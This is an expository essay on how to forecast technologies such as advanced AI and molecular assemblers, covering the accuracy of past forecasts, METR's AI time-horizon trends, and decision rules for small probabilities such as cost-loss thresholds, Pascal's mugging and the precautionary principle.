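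### Larger collections of forecasts

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors rated the predictions' average accuracy at 0.76. Accuracy again varied by field, differing significantly between technologies that gather or process information and those meant to have physical effects. Military forecasters may have an advantage over Kahn and Wiener, because armies often pay for the systems their own planners describe.

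The broadest study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), drew 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents and verified the outcomes of 435. It counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

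| Method | Forecasts verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extrapolating trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

People who extrapolated numerical trends did three times as well as experts, but they were mostly predicting different things. Of their 38 successes, 19 came from one NASA study of space and 17 from United Nations projections of urban and rural population. Population is unusually easy to project because most people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which predicted, among other things, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had carried bazookas since 1942.

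Mullins also found that the success rate hardly depended on how far ahead people looked. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer periods. The scoring rule may explain much of this, because it allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine.

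Muehlhauser had commissioned this study for Open Philanthropy, and concluded that it and others like it were hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often too vague to grade. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would count. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether 50% accuracy is good or bad for them. Simple rival methods are also rarely available for comparison, and he didn't find Mullins's comparison with random guessing convincing.

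A forecaster's score can depend more on the grader's standards than on the forecasts. An admirer of Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. The blogger Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim and got 7%. Luu also graded other futurists, most of whom did badly, and found more accurate predictors among people with deep knowledge of one industry. That comparison is weak evidence, because Luu admits to picking the accurate predictors from memory.

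### When a trend is good evidence

Before relying on a trend, a forecaster should check that the measure depends on the same abilities as the capability being forecast, and that whatever has driven the improvement can continue. The forecaster also needs to know roughly how much more improvement the capability requires.

We can calculate how much it matters whether the measure is relevant. Suppose that if a test depends on the same abilities as a capability, steady progress on it has a 90% chance of appearing when the capability is coming and a 10% chance when it isn't. If the test is irrelevant, let the chance of steady progress be 80% either way, because researchers tend to improve at whatever they measure. A forecaster who is only 50% sure that the test is relevant has to average the two cases:

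(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.85 / 0.45 ≈ 1.9

| Confidence that the test is relevant | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

Halving the forecaster's confidence removes most of the record's weight as evidence, because progress on irrelevant tests is so common that such a record would be unsurprising even if the capability never arrived.

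Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing show how the drivers of a trend can run out. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would add more than a year every year. At that rate, the average person's expected remaining life would grow as they aged. Luu points out that the real gain was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which can't continue once they have caught up. People who already lived long lives were gaining much more slowly.

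Luu makes a similar criticism of Kurzweil's forecasts about computer chips. Kurzweil fitted a curve to past improvements and expected them to accelerate. Chip engineers knew at the time that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, because they understood what had produced those gains.

We can't use even a reliable trend to predict when a capability will arrive if we don't know how much more improvement it needs. If performance doubles every year and a capability needs eight more doublings, it should arrive in about eight years. If it might need between three and thirty more doublings, it could take three to thirty years. Knowing how much improvement is needed isn't enough either, as the long history of fusion research shows.

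### The tournament of 2022

The forecasting tournament that gave low odds to Olympiad gold ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

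Several of these concerned standard tests for language models. MATH contains problems from school competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
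| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind them all. Multiplying the ratios in each row, which would be right only if they were independent, gives a ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. A cautious reader might treat the four results as little more than one surprise and use a ratio of perhaps 4.

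The results on climate technology are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had been more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

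Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts did considerably better than individual forecasters but still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The simple rules are good at such questions, so their success doesn't show that they would have predicted a gold medal.

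Later results may show a clearer difference in accuracy between the two groups. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

### What the trend could have shown in 2022

When researchers released the MATH test in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of its problems. In June 2022, Google's language model Minerva solved 50%. Christiano and Yudkowsky had given their estimates for Olympiad gold before this result, in February, but tournament participants had until the end of October to take it into account.

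MATH scores can't go above 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer than the score itself. The odds rose from about 0.075 to 1 in roughly 15 months. Another rise of the same proportion would have brought them to about 13, or a score of 93%, by September 2023. The best models reached about 95% a year later. This method is crude and uses only two data points, but it was much closer than assuming progress would stall.

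MATH was a relevant but imperfect test for the Olympiad, because its graders check only the final answer, while Olympiad judges read a full proof. The drivers of improvement could continue, since companies could afford much larger models and there was more mathematical text to train on. The weak point was the distance still to cover, because even the hardest MATH problems were well below Olympiad standard and nobody had a scale that covered both.

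Suppose a forecaster thought that a jump like Minerva's had a 30% chance of happening by mid-2022 if gold was coming by 2025, and a 10% chance otherwise. That likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised Christiano's estimate from 8% to 21%. Someone who reasoned carefully from the trend could have reached about one in five, nearly ten times the superforecasters' figure. They still would have had no good reason to expect gold.

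Better evidence arrived in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. The systems took up to three days on some problems, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language, but the score showed how close they were to gold. If such a result had a 60% chance of appearing if gold was coming in 2025 and a 5% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio was 12, which would have raised the forecast from 21% to 76%. These figures are invented, but it is realistic that a near miss on the exact capability should count for much more than rapid progress on a related test.

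### The record in late 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the most widely used measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Researchers then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

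Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent itself works.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 as 4 minutes in March 2023. It was 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the tasks had become too easy to measure the horizon precisely. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, or almost four doublings.

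*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November after the group added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

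At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a 40-hour horizon would become 400 hours by late 2027. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a slower average rate for 2019 to early 2025, one doubling every seven months. If progress returned to that pace, the horizon in late 2027 would be about 130 hours.

These rates depend partly on how researchers measure them. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Neither change is large enough to cast doubt on the overall growth, since the horizon had risen more than a hundredfold in three years.

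Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the index's rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. About five points have corresponded to one doubling of the METR horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year implies a doubling roughly every four months. The two measures agree quite well, but their agreement adds little evidence because they mostly rate the same models on similar tasks.

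Models have also improved quickly on tests designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI must work out the rules and goals of small interactive puzzles without being told them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecaster with only the March scores would have had no trend to extrapolate. A score near zero is also weak evidence of how far a model is from succeeding, because a system just short of the required ability can fail almost every puzzle.

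### Whether the drivers can continue

Part of the recent improvement comes from AI systems helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup.

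METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. If they are right, progress could slow when investors stop paying for it.

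Sceptics often point out that growth which looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Suppose the horizon is heading for a ceiling L and follows the standard curve of this kind. Its growth rate when it has reached y is

k × (1 − y/L)

where k is the rate at the start. When the horizon is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of the original rate, so a doubling that used to take 3.6 months takes 4. Nobody could reliably notice this, given that a new set of tasks changed METR's estimate by a fifth. Yet only about three doublings would remain. A smooth record is therefore poor evidence that a ceiling is far away.

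A record of steady improvement is poor evidence about whether a ceiling is close. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. It rejects S-shaped fits because progress has shown no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, tiny changes in the data move the estimated ceiling enormously. Forecasters who assume that a ceiling is near need some reason other than the trend.

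Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a rough starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend. It gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 7/8 (88%) chance of lasting another year, but only a 7/31 (23%) chance of lasting until 2050. Someone who knows how much companies plan to spend and what AI contributes to research should be able to improve on the one-year figure, but the 2050 figure is much harder to improve on.

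### Tests and real work

Perhaps the more serious objection is that the tests measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the result of most of them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that such tasks are too unrealistic to provide much evidence about whether AI can replace workers, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

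The second complaint casts more doubt on the level of the horizon than on its growth. If METR's workers were twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, which is quite possible because very long tasks are expensive to test on people.

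OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models.

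In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that common extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time has increased much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

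Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures shows how this can be true while the agents improve rapidly. The calculation is rough because it uses two data points for each month and extends the curve to much shorter tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

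The time horizon at 50% success grew almost as fast on real work as on METR's tests. The horizon at 80% success hardly grew on real work, because agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a forecaster has to decide how reliable a system must be before it counts as having a capability. An AI that wins gold once has met Yudkowsky and Christiano's condition, whereas an assembler would have to be far more reliable.

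Work that requires judgment is a further problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

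*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One likely cause is that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt in seconds, but badly when success takes months to confirm or people disagree about what success is.

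An automatic score doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where anyone can check the result with a clock. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Those models are now a generation old, but volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, and the rest required new ideas as well as a way to check them.

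For verifiable tasks, it seems reasonable to expect the trend to continue for a year or two unless specific evidence points against it. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on such tasks, including the Olympiad. For open-ended work, the record is shorter, the scores are lower, and progress on the familiar tests has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1.

### From software to the assembler

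An AI system can design a molecular machine on a computer, but only an experiment can show whether the design works. Chemists can simulate some reactions well enough to provide a fast check, and an AI could learn from those simulations. When a simulation doesn't clearly favor one outcome, as with Blue and colleagues' tool on bare silicon, the AI has to wait for someone to run the microscope experiment.

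Measures of AI progress contain almost nothing about building with individual atoms, so a forecaster would do better to look for a trend in that work itself. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology built a memory of about 8,000 bits, each stored in the position of a missing chlorine atom. Going from 35 atoms to 8,000 bits took nearly eight doublings in 27 years, or about one every three and a half years.

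The nine carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed in 2026 contain 18 atoms. An object with a million atoms, which would still be far too small to see, is almost 16 doublings away. At the historical rate, experimenters would reach a million atoms in about 2080. To reach that number by 2050, they would need to double the count every year and a half.

This trend is only loosely related to progress toward an assembler. The earlier teams slid atoms or gaps across a flat surface, which is easier than bonding carbon into a solid. A slow microscope that made a million-atom object would also not be an assembler. But hardly anyone has tried to make such objects larger, and one well-funded company might advance faster than the whole field did before.

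AI could speed up assembler research, but how much depends on whether it speeds up the experiments or only the design. If experiments take 80% of the research time, even instantaneous design would make the research only 1.25 times as fast. Using Davidson's formula with the earlier assumptions of a 1/300 first-trial probability and a tenth of a normal field's effort, that speedup from 2030 onward would raise the chance of an assembler by 2050 from 0.8% to 1%. If AI systems also ran the experiments and made the whole process ten times as fast, the chance would be 6.6%. These figures assume that an assembler is feasible.

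Oak Ridge's molecule-moving AI is one early sign that AI will speed up experiments. Another is Anthropic's report, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier models, including on tasks it wasn't trained for. Anthropic also says that many of AI's benefits, such as faster laboratory research, depend on its ability to act in the physical world.

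Robots that can unscrew a bottle cap are still a long way from a laboratory that runs thousands of atomic microscopes in parallel. To judge whether AI is bringing the assembler closer, a forecaster should track how many bonding operations laboratories complete each day, what share fail, and the size of the largest structure they finish. If AI-run laboratories doubled that size every year for five years without an increase in errors, that would be much stronger evidence than another record on a programming test.

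## How probable is probable enough to act on

American regulators often ignore a chemical if it gives a person less than a one in a million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Planners who protect buildings against flooding may ignore any flood rarer than one in a hundred years, although such a flood can have about a 50% chance of happening during a 70-year life, which is 500,000 times the cancer cut-off. Both cut-offs appear in *Why De Minimis?* (2007), by the legal scholar Matthew Adler. Philosophers disagree even more widely, and have put the boundary of a negligible probability anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion.

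"Non-negligible" has no fixed value, because whether a probability is high enough to act on depends on what people could do about the danger and what they would have to give up to do it.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if a certain event happened. Let p be the probability of the event. A planner who takes the measure pays C whatever happens. A planner who doesn't take it loses L with probability p, so the expected loss is pL. The measure is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

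p > C / L

This ratio is the decision threshold. Only p depends on how likely the event is.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance that people will build an assembler from an AI system's design by 2050. Suppose also that an assembler would do $1 trillion of damage if the world had not prepared for it. Monitoring the relevant laboratories would cost $500 million over the whole period and give enough warning to avert a fifth of the damage. Banning AI systems from designing molecules would avert nine-tenths of the damage but cost $50 billion in delayed medicines and materials. All these figures are invented.

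| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | Expected saving at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | 0.25% | $1 billion |
| Ban | $50 billion | $900 billion | 5.6% | $4.5 billion |

The same 0.5% probability justifies monitoring but falls far short of justifying the ban, so whether the assembler is "a serious risk" depends on the measure under consideration.

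Monitoring could change the decision about the ban. Suppose the monitors see a laboratory demonstrate a machine that reloads its own tools and corrects its own mistakes. If such a demonstration by 2035 had a 60% chance of happening if an assembler was coming and a 2% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 30. The probability of an assembler would rise from 0.5% to about 13%, which is enough to justify the ban if its costs and benefits haven't changed.

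This simple rule measures delayed medicines and physical damage in the same units, which people may refuse to do. It also assumes that the planner cares only about the average result. A government that could not recover from the loss may reasonably give up more than pL to avoid it, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

### Stakes and estimates

Forecasters can easily let the stakes affect their estimates. One who wants the monitoring programme may worry that 0.5% sounds too small to win support, and report 10% to be on the safe side. At 10%, the ban would save an expected $90 billion and so appears well worth its $50 billion cost. Raising p because the loss is serious counts that seriousness twice, since the planner already multiplies p by L.

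An opponent of the ban can just as easily make the opposite mistake and say that an assembler is impossible because the ban seems absurd. If planners believe this, they will cancel the monitoring too, which was worth twice its cost. Rabi avoided both mistakes when he accepted Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction and objected only to calling that probability remote.

A forecaster can check whether the stakes have biased a probability estimate by imagining different stakes. If a molecular assembler could make only ornaments, the chemistry would be just as hard. People do work harder on inventions that matter more, so a forecaster should count that extra effort as evidence, but not the importance itself.

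### Pascal's mugging

As L grows, the threshold C/L falls towards zero, so an extremely large loss or gain can justify acting on almost any probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue, using the name Yudkowsky had given it two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise to pay ten times the wallet's value. The mugger then offers 2,000 times its value, but Pascal doubts that he has so much money and lowers the probability.

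The mugger next claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth an expected 100 happy days, more than the one he would give up, so Pascal gives him the wallet.

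The mugger is no more believable in this story, but the threshold falls to 1 in 10^18, a hundredth of Pascal's probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the general principle, which philosophers call fanaticism: any chance of winning a prize, however small, is better than a certainty of something good if the prize is large enough.

The problem can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint of beer for £2, saying the money could decide whether a company produces a vaccine against a plague. Pascal gives the whole story a probability of one in a billion times one in a million, or 1 in 10^15. The mugger replies that without the plague, humanity could last another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time. That is 10^18 years of life, so the expected value of the £2 is 1,000 years of life.

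Pascal's first answer, that larger promises are less credible, suggests one solution. If a prize ten times as large is always at most a tenth as likely, raising the offer never helps the mugger. This assumption is plausible for money but less so for magic or the future of humanity, because someone who could deliver a trillion happy days might find it no harder to deliver a quadrillion.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) gives another reason for Pascal to refuse the mugger. For all Pascal knows, he may have just as good a chance of an equally vast reward if he keeps his wallet, and he has no reason to count only the possibility that the mugger mentioned. This argument works well when the mugger's story has no evidence behind it, because the opposite story is equally credible. Once there is real evidence for one side, even weak evidence, the two possibilities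 no longer cancel out.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people may treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he says that people who always maximize expected value will very probably, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door".

One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game. A dealer tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each length of game adds $1 to the expected payment, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The total is infinite, so someone who cared only about expected dollars would pay any price to play, even though they would almost certainly lose most of it. If the player ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million, only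 the first 19 lengths count and the game is worth $19.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a cut-off for ignoring small probabilities gives different answers depending on how people group a risk. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, and a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one in a million chance of dying. In a village of 100 people, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 10,000, so the village ignores the risk. If all the villages do the same, about ten people die.

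Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that the obvious remedy, applying the cut-off to the whole population, would require a regulator to predict the combined danger from all chemicals, including those not yet introduced, before ignoring any risk. They note that a cut-off was supposed to save that work. Small risks also add up in ordinary life. A driver could treat the risk of each journey as negligible and never wear a seat belt, although the chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime is about 1 in 100.

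An analyst can split possibilities as well as people. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who ignore improbable outcomes will act differently depending on how the world is described. For example, a 0.5% chance of an assembler is well above a cut-off of 1 in 100,000. But if an analyst divides it equally among 1,000 possible designs, each has a chance of 1 in 200,000, and a planner who checks them one at a time will ignore them all.

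Barrington adds that a cut-off makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, an analyst comparing paints for a playground has to rank two as equal if they differ only in a danger whose probability is below the cut-off, even though the safer one may cost no more. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, however sophisticated, either leads back to something like fanaticism or produces circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

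Adler concludes that fully rational policymakers would have no use for probability cut-offs, but that policymakers with limited time and knowledge might. He doubts that anyone knows which cut-offs are justified for them. It seems defensible for planners to use a cut-off only to decide what to study first, provided that they group related risks before applying it and reconsider a risk that falls below it when a precaution would take little money or effort.

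Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes justifies rounding the probability down to zero. A lottery player can know that a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, but Pascal can't know the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Monton's cut-off concerns what to do rather than what the evidence can show, so it would let people ignore even the lottery player's known chance if it was small enough.

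These puzzles don't matter much for the assembler, because even the lower estimate from reference classes, about 1 in 2,500, is above most proposed cut-offs. People who want governments to monitor the field can make their case with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as they would for floods.

### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Sometimes people have no probability that they trust. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) studied how to argue in that situation. He explains that engineers developed risk analysis for well-defined dangers in familiar technologies, so it helps little with machines that may never exist. People then tend to argue from what a technology "can" do. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for one that draws a conclusion solely from the fact that an action may have a certain consequence.

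Some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it may be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. Now suppose somebody wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices may turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

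The cost–loss rule explains the difference. The visitor gives up almost nothing by putting the pistol down, so even a minute probability is enough to justify doing so. Stopping the research would mean giving up a possible cure, so it requires a much higher probability. The word "may" does not specify the probability in either case.

Hansson worries mainly that people can invent such arguments without limit. For example, almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Because this possibility applies about equally to every option, planners should usually leave it out and keep those specific to the choice in front of them. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against choosing the ones that suit a conclusion already reached.

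Hansson offers two tests. One, the test of alternative effects, checks whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, some people oppose research on insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if reliable intelligence makes war less likely. Opponents can answer that terrorists might use the robots, and supporters can reply that the robots would help find terrorists. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but he wants the test to make both sides state their assumptions.

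The test of alternative causes is whether the effect would be just as plausible without the action. Critics have warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever technology was funded instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology could lead to cheap desalination, but so could biotechnology, so without a credible outline of a method, the prospect is only a reason to fund research in general.

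Both tests are useful for judging the argument that companies should not let AI systems design molecules because this could lead to an assembler and then to weapons that no inspector could detect. An assembler could also make better detectors, and mere possibility gives no reason to expect one more than the other. The argument therefore needs evidence that assemblers would help attackers more than defenders. It is also weakened by alternative causes, since engineered microbes might provide weapons that are hard to detect without any assembler.

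A narrower argument is stronger. An AI might design an assembler that builds copies of itself from common materials, and the copies might multiply out of control. Few other inventions could have that effect, although engineered microbes are again an exception. It is at least as plausible that self-copying machines could make useful goods very cheaply. But if designers could get most of that benefit from machines that need a special ingredient to copy themselves, requiring the ingredient would sacrifice little of it. As with the pistol, such a precaution makes sense even though the broader ban remains unjustified.

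If the possibility of an assembler fails a test for whether to act on it, then it is a poor reason for that particular decision, but the assembler is no less likely to be built. Anyone who lowers the probability for that reason is again confusing the case for acting with the evidence about the machine.

Hansson later built the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
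2. Ask scientists to make the arguments more specific, or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it is new, if its effects have no limit in space or time, or if it would disturb a complex system such as an ecosystem.
5. Choose an action that people could still defend afterwards, however things turned out.

The last step comes from *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007). A planner imagines that one possible future has happened and looks back at the decision, judging it by present values and by what people could have known at the time. After a disaster with an assembler, a planner would struggle to defend having rejected cheap monitoring. In the far more likely future where no assembler arrived, it might be hard to defend having banned useful research on a 0.5% chance.

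The fourth step is harder to defend. A new machine that could permanently affect the whole world may deserve study first, but because it is new, there is little evidence about it. Unless researchers also have some idea of how probable such machines are, this step could lead them to study the most extravagant ideas first.

### What counts as a real possibility

Judges have had to decide when a possible harm justifies a ban. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, which produced the drug, sued, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban (Case T-13/99, 2002).

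The judges did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but they said governments cannot base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", according to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's decisions. Officials must first have a risk assessment that covers both how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

The court set no minimum probability, but it required some scientific support before costs were weighed. By analogy, a ban on AI-designed molecules that relied only on the assembler would probably fail, because most of the steps towards building one are still untested. A monitoring programme would probably be easier to justify, because it doesn't stop a company from selling anything.

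Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, gives a philosophical version of this two-stage approach. The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. In his account, a harm must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, which stays the same however frightening the harm is. Once it does, the worse the harm would be, the less further evidence people need before acting. He thinks fears about the health effects of 5G networks fail at the first stage, so the severity of those effects isn't considered.

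Hopster suggests that a harm can count as a real possibility if scientists understand the mechanism that would cause it, independent lines of evidence point to it, similar things have happened before, or well-informed experts agree that it could happen. He accepts that the boundary is vague, but thinks there are clear cases on either side. The assembler is somewhere in between, because it has only partial precedents and experts disagree about it.

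Hopster also considers what to do when people doubt the probability. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but scientists are only 50% confident in the model. He would multiply the two numbers to get 9%, provided that the outcome stays fixed and is already the worst realistic one. The 9% leaves out the chance of a collapse if the model is wrong. If that chance is 10%, the total should be 14%.

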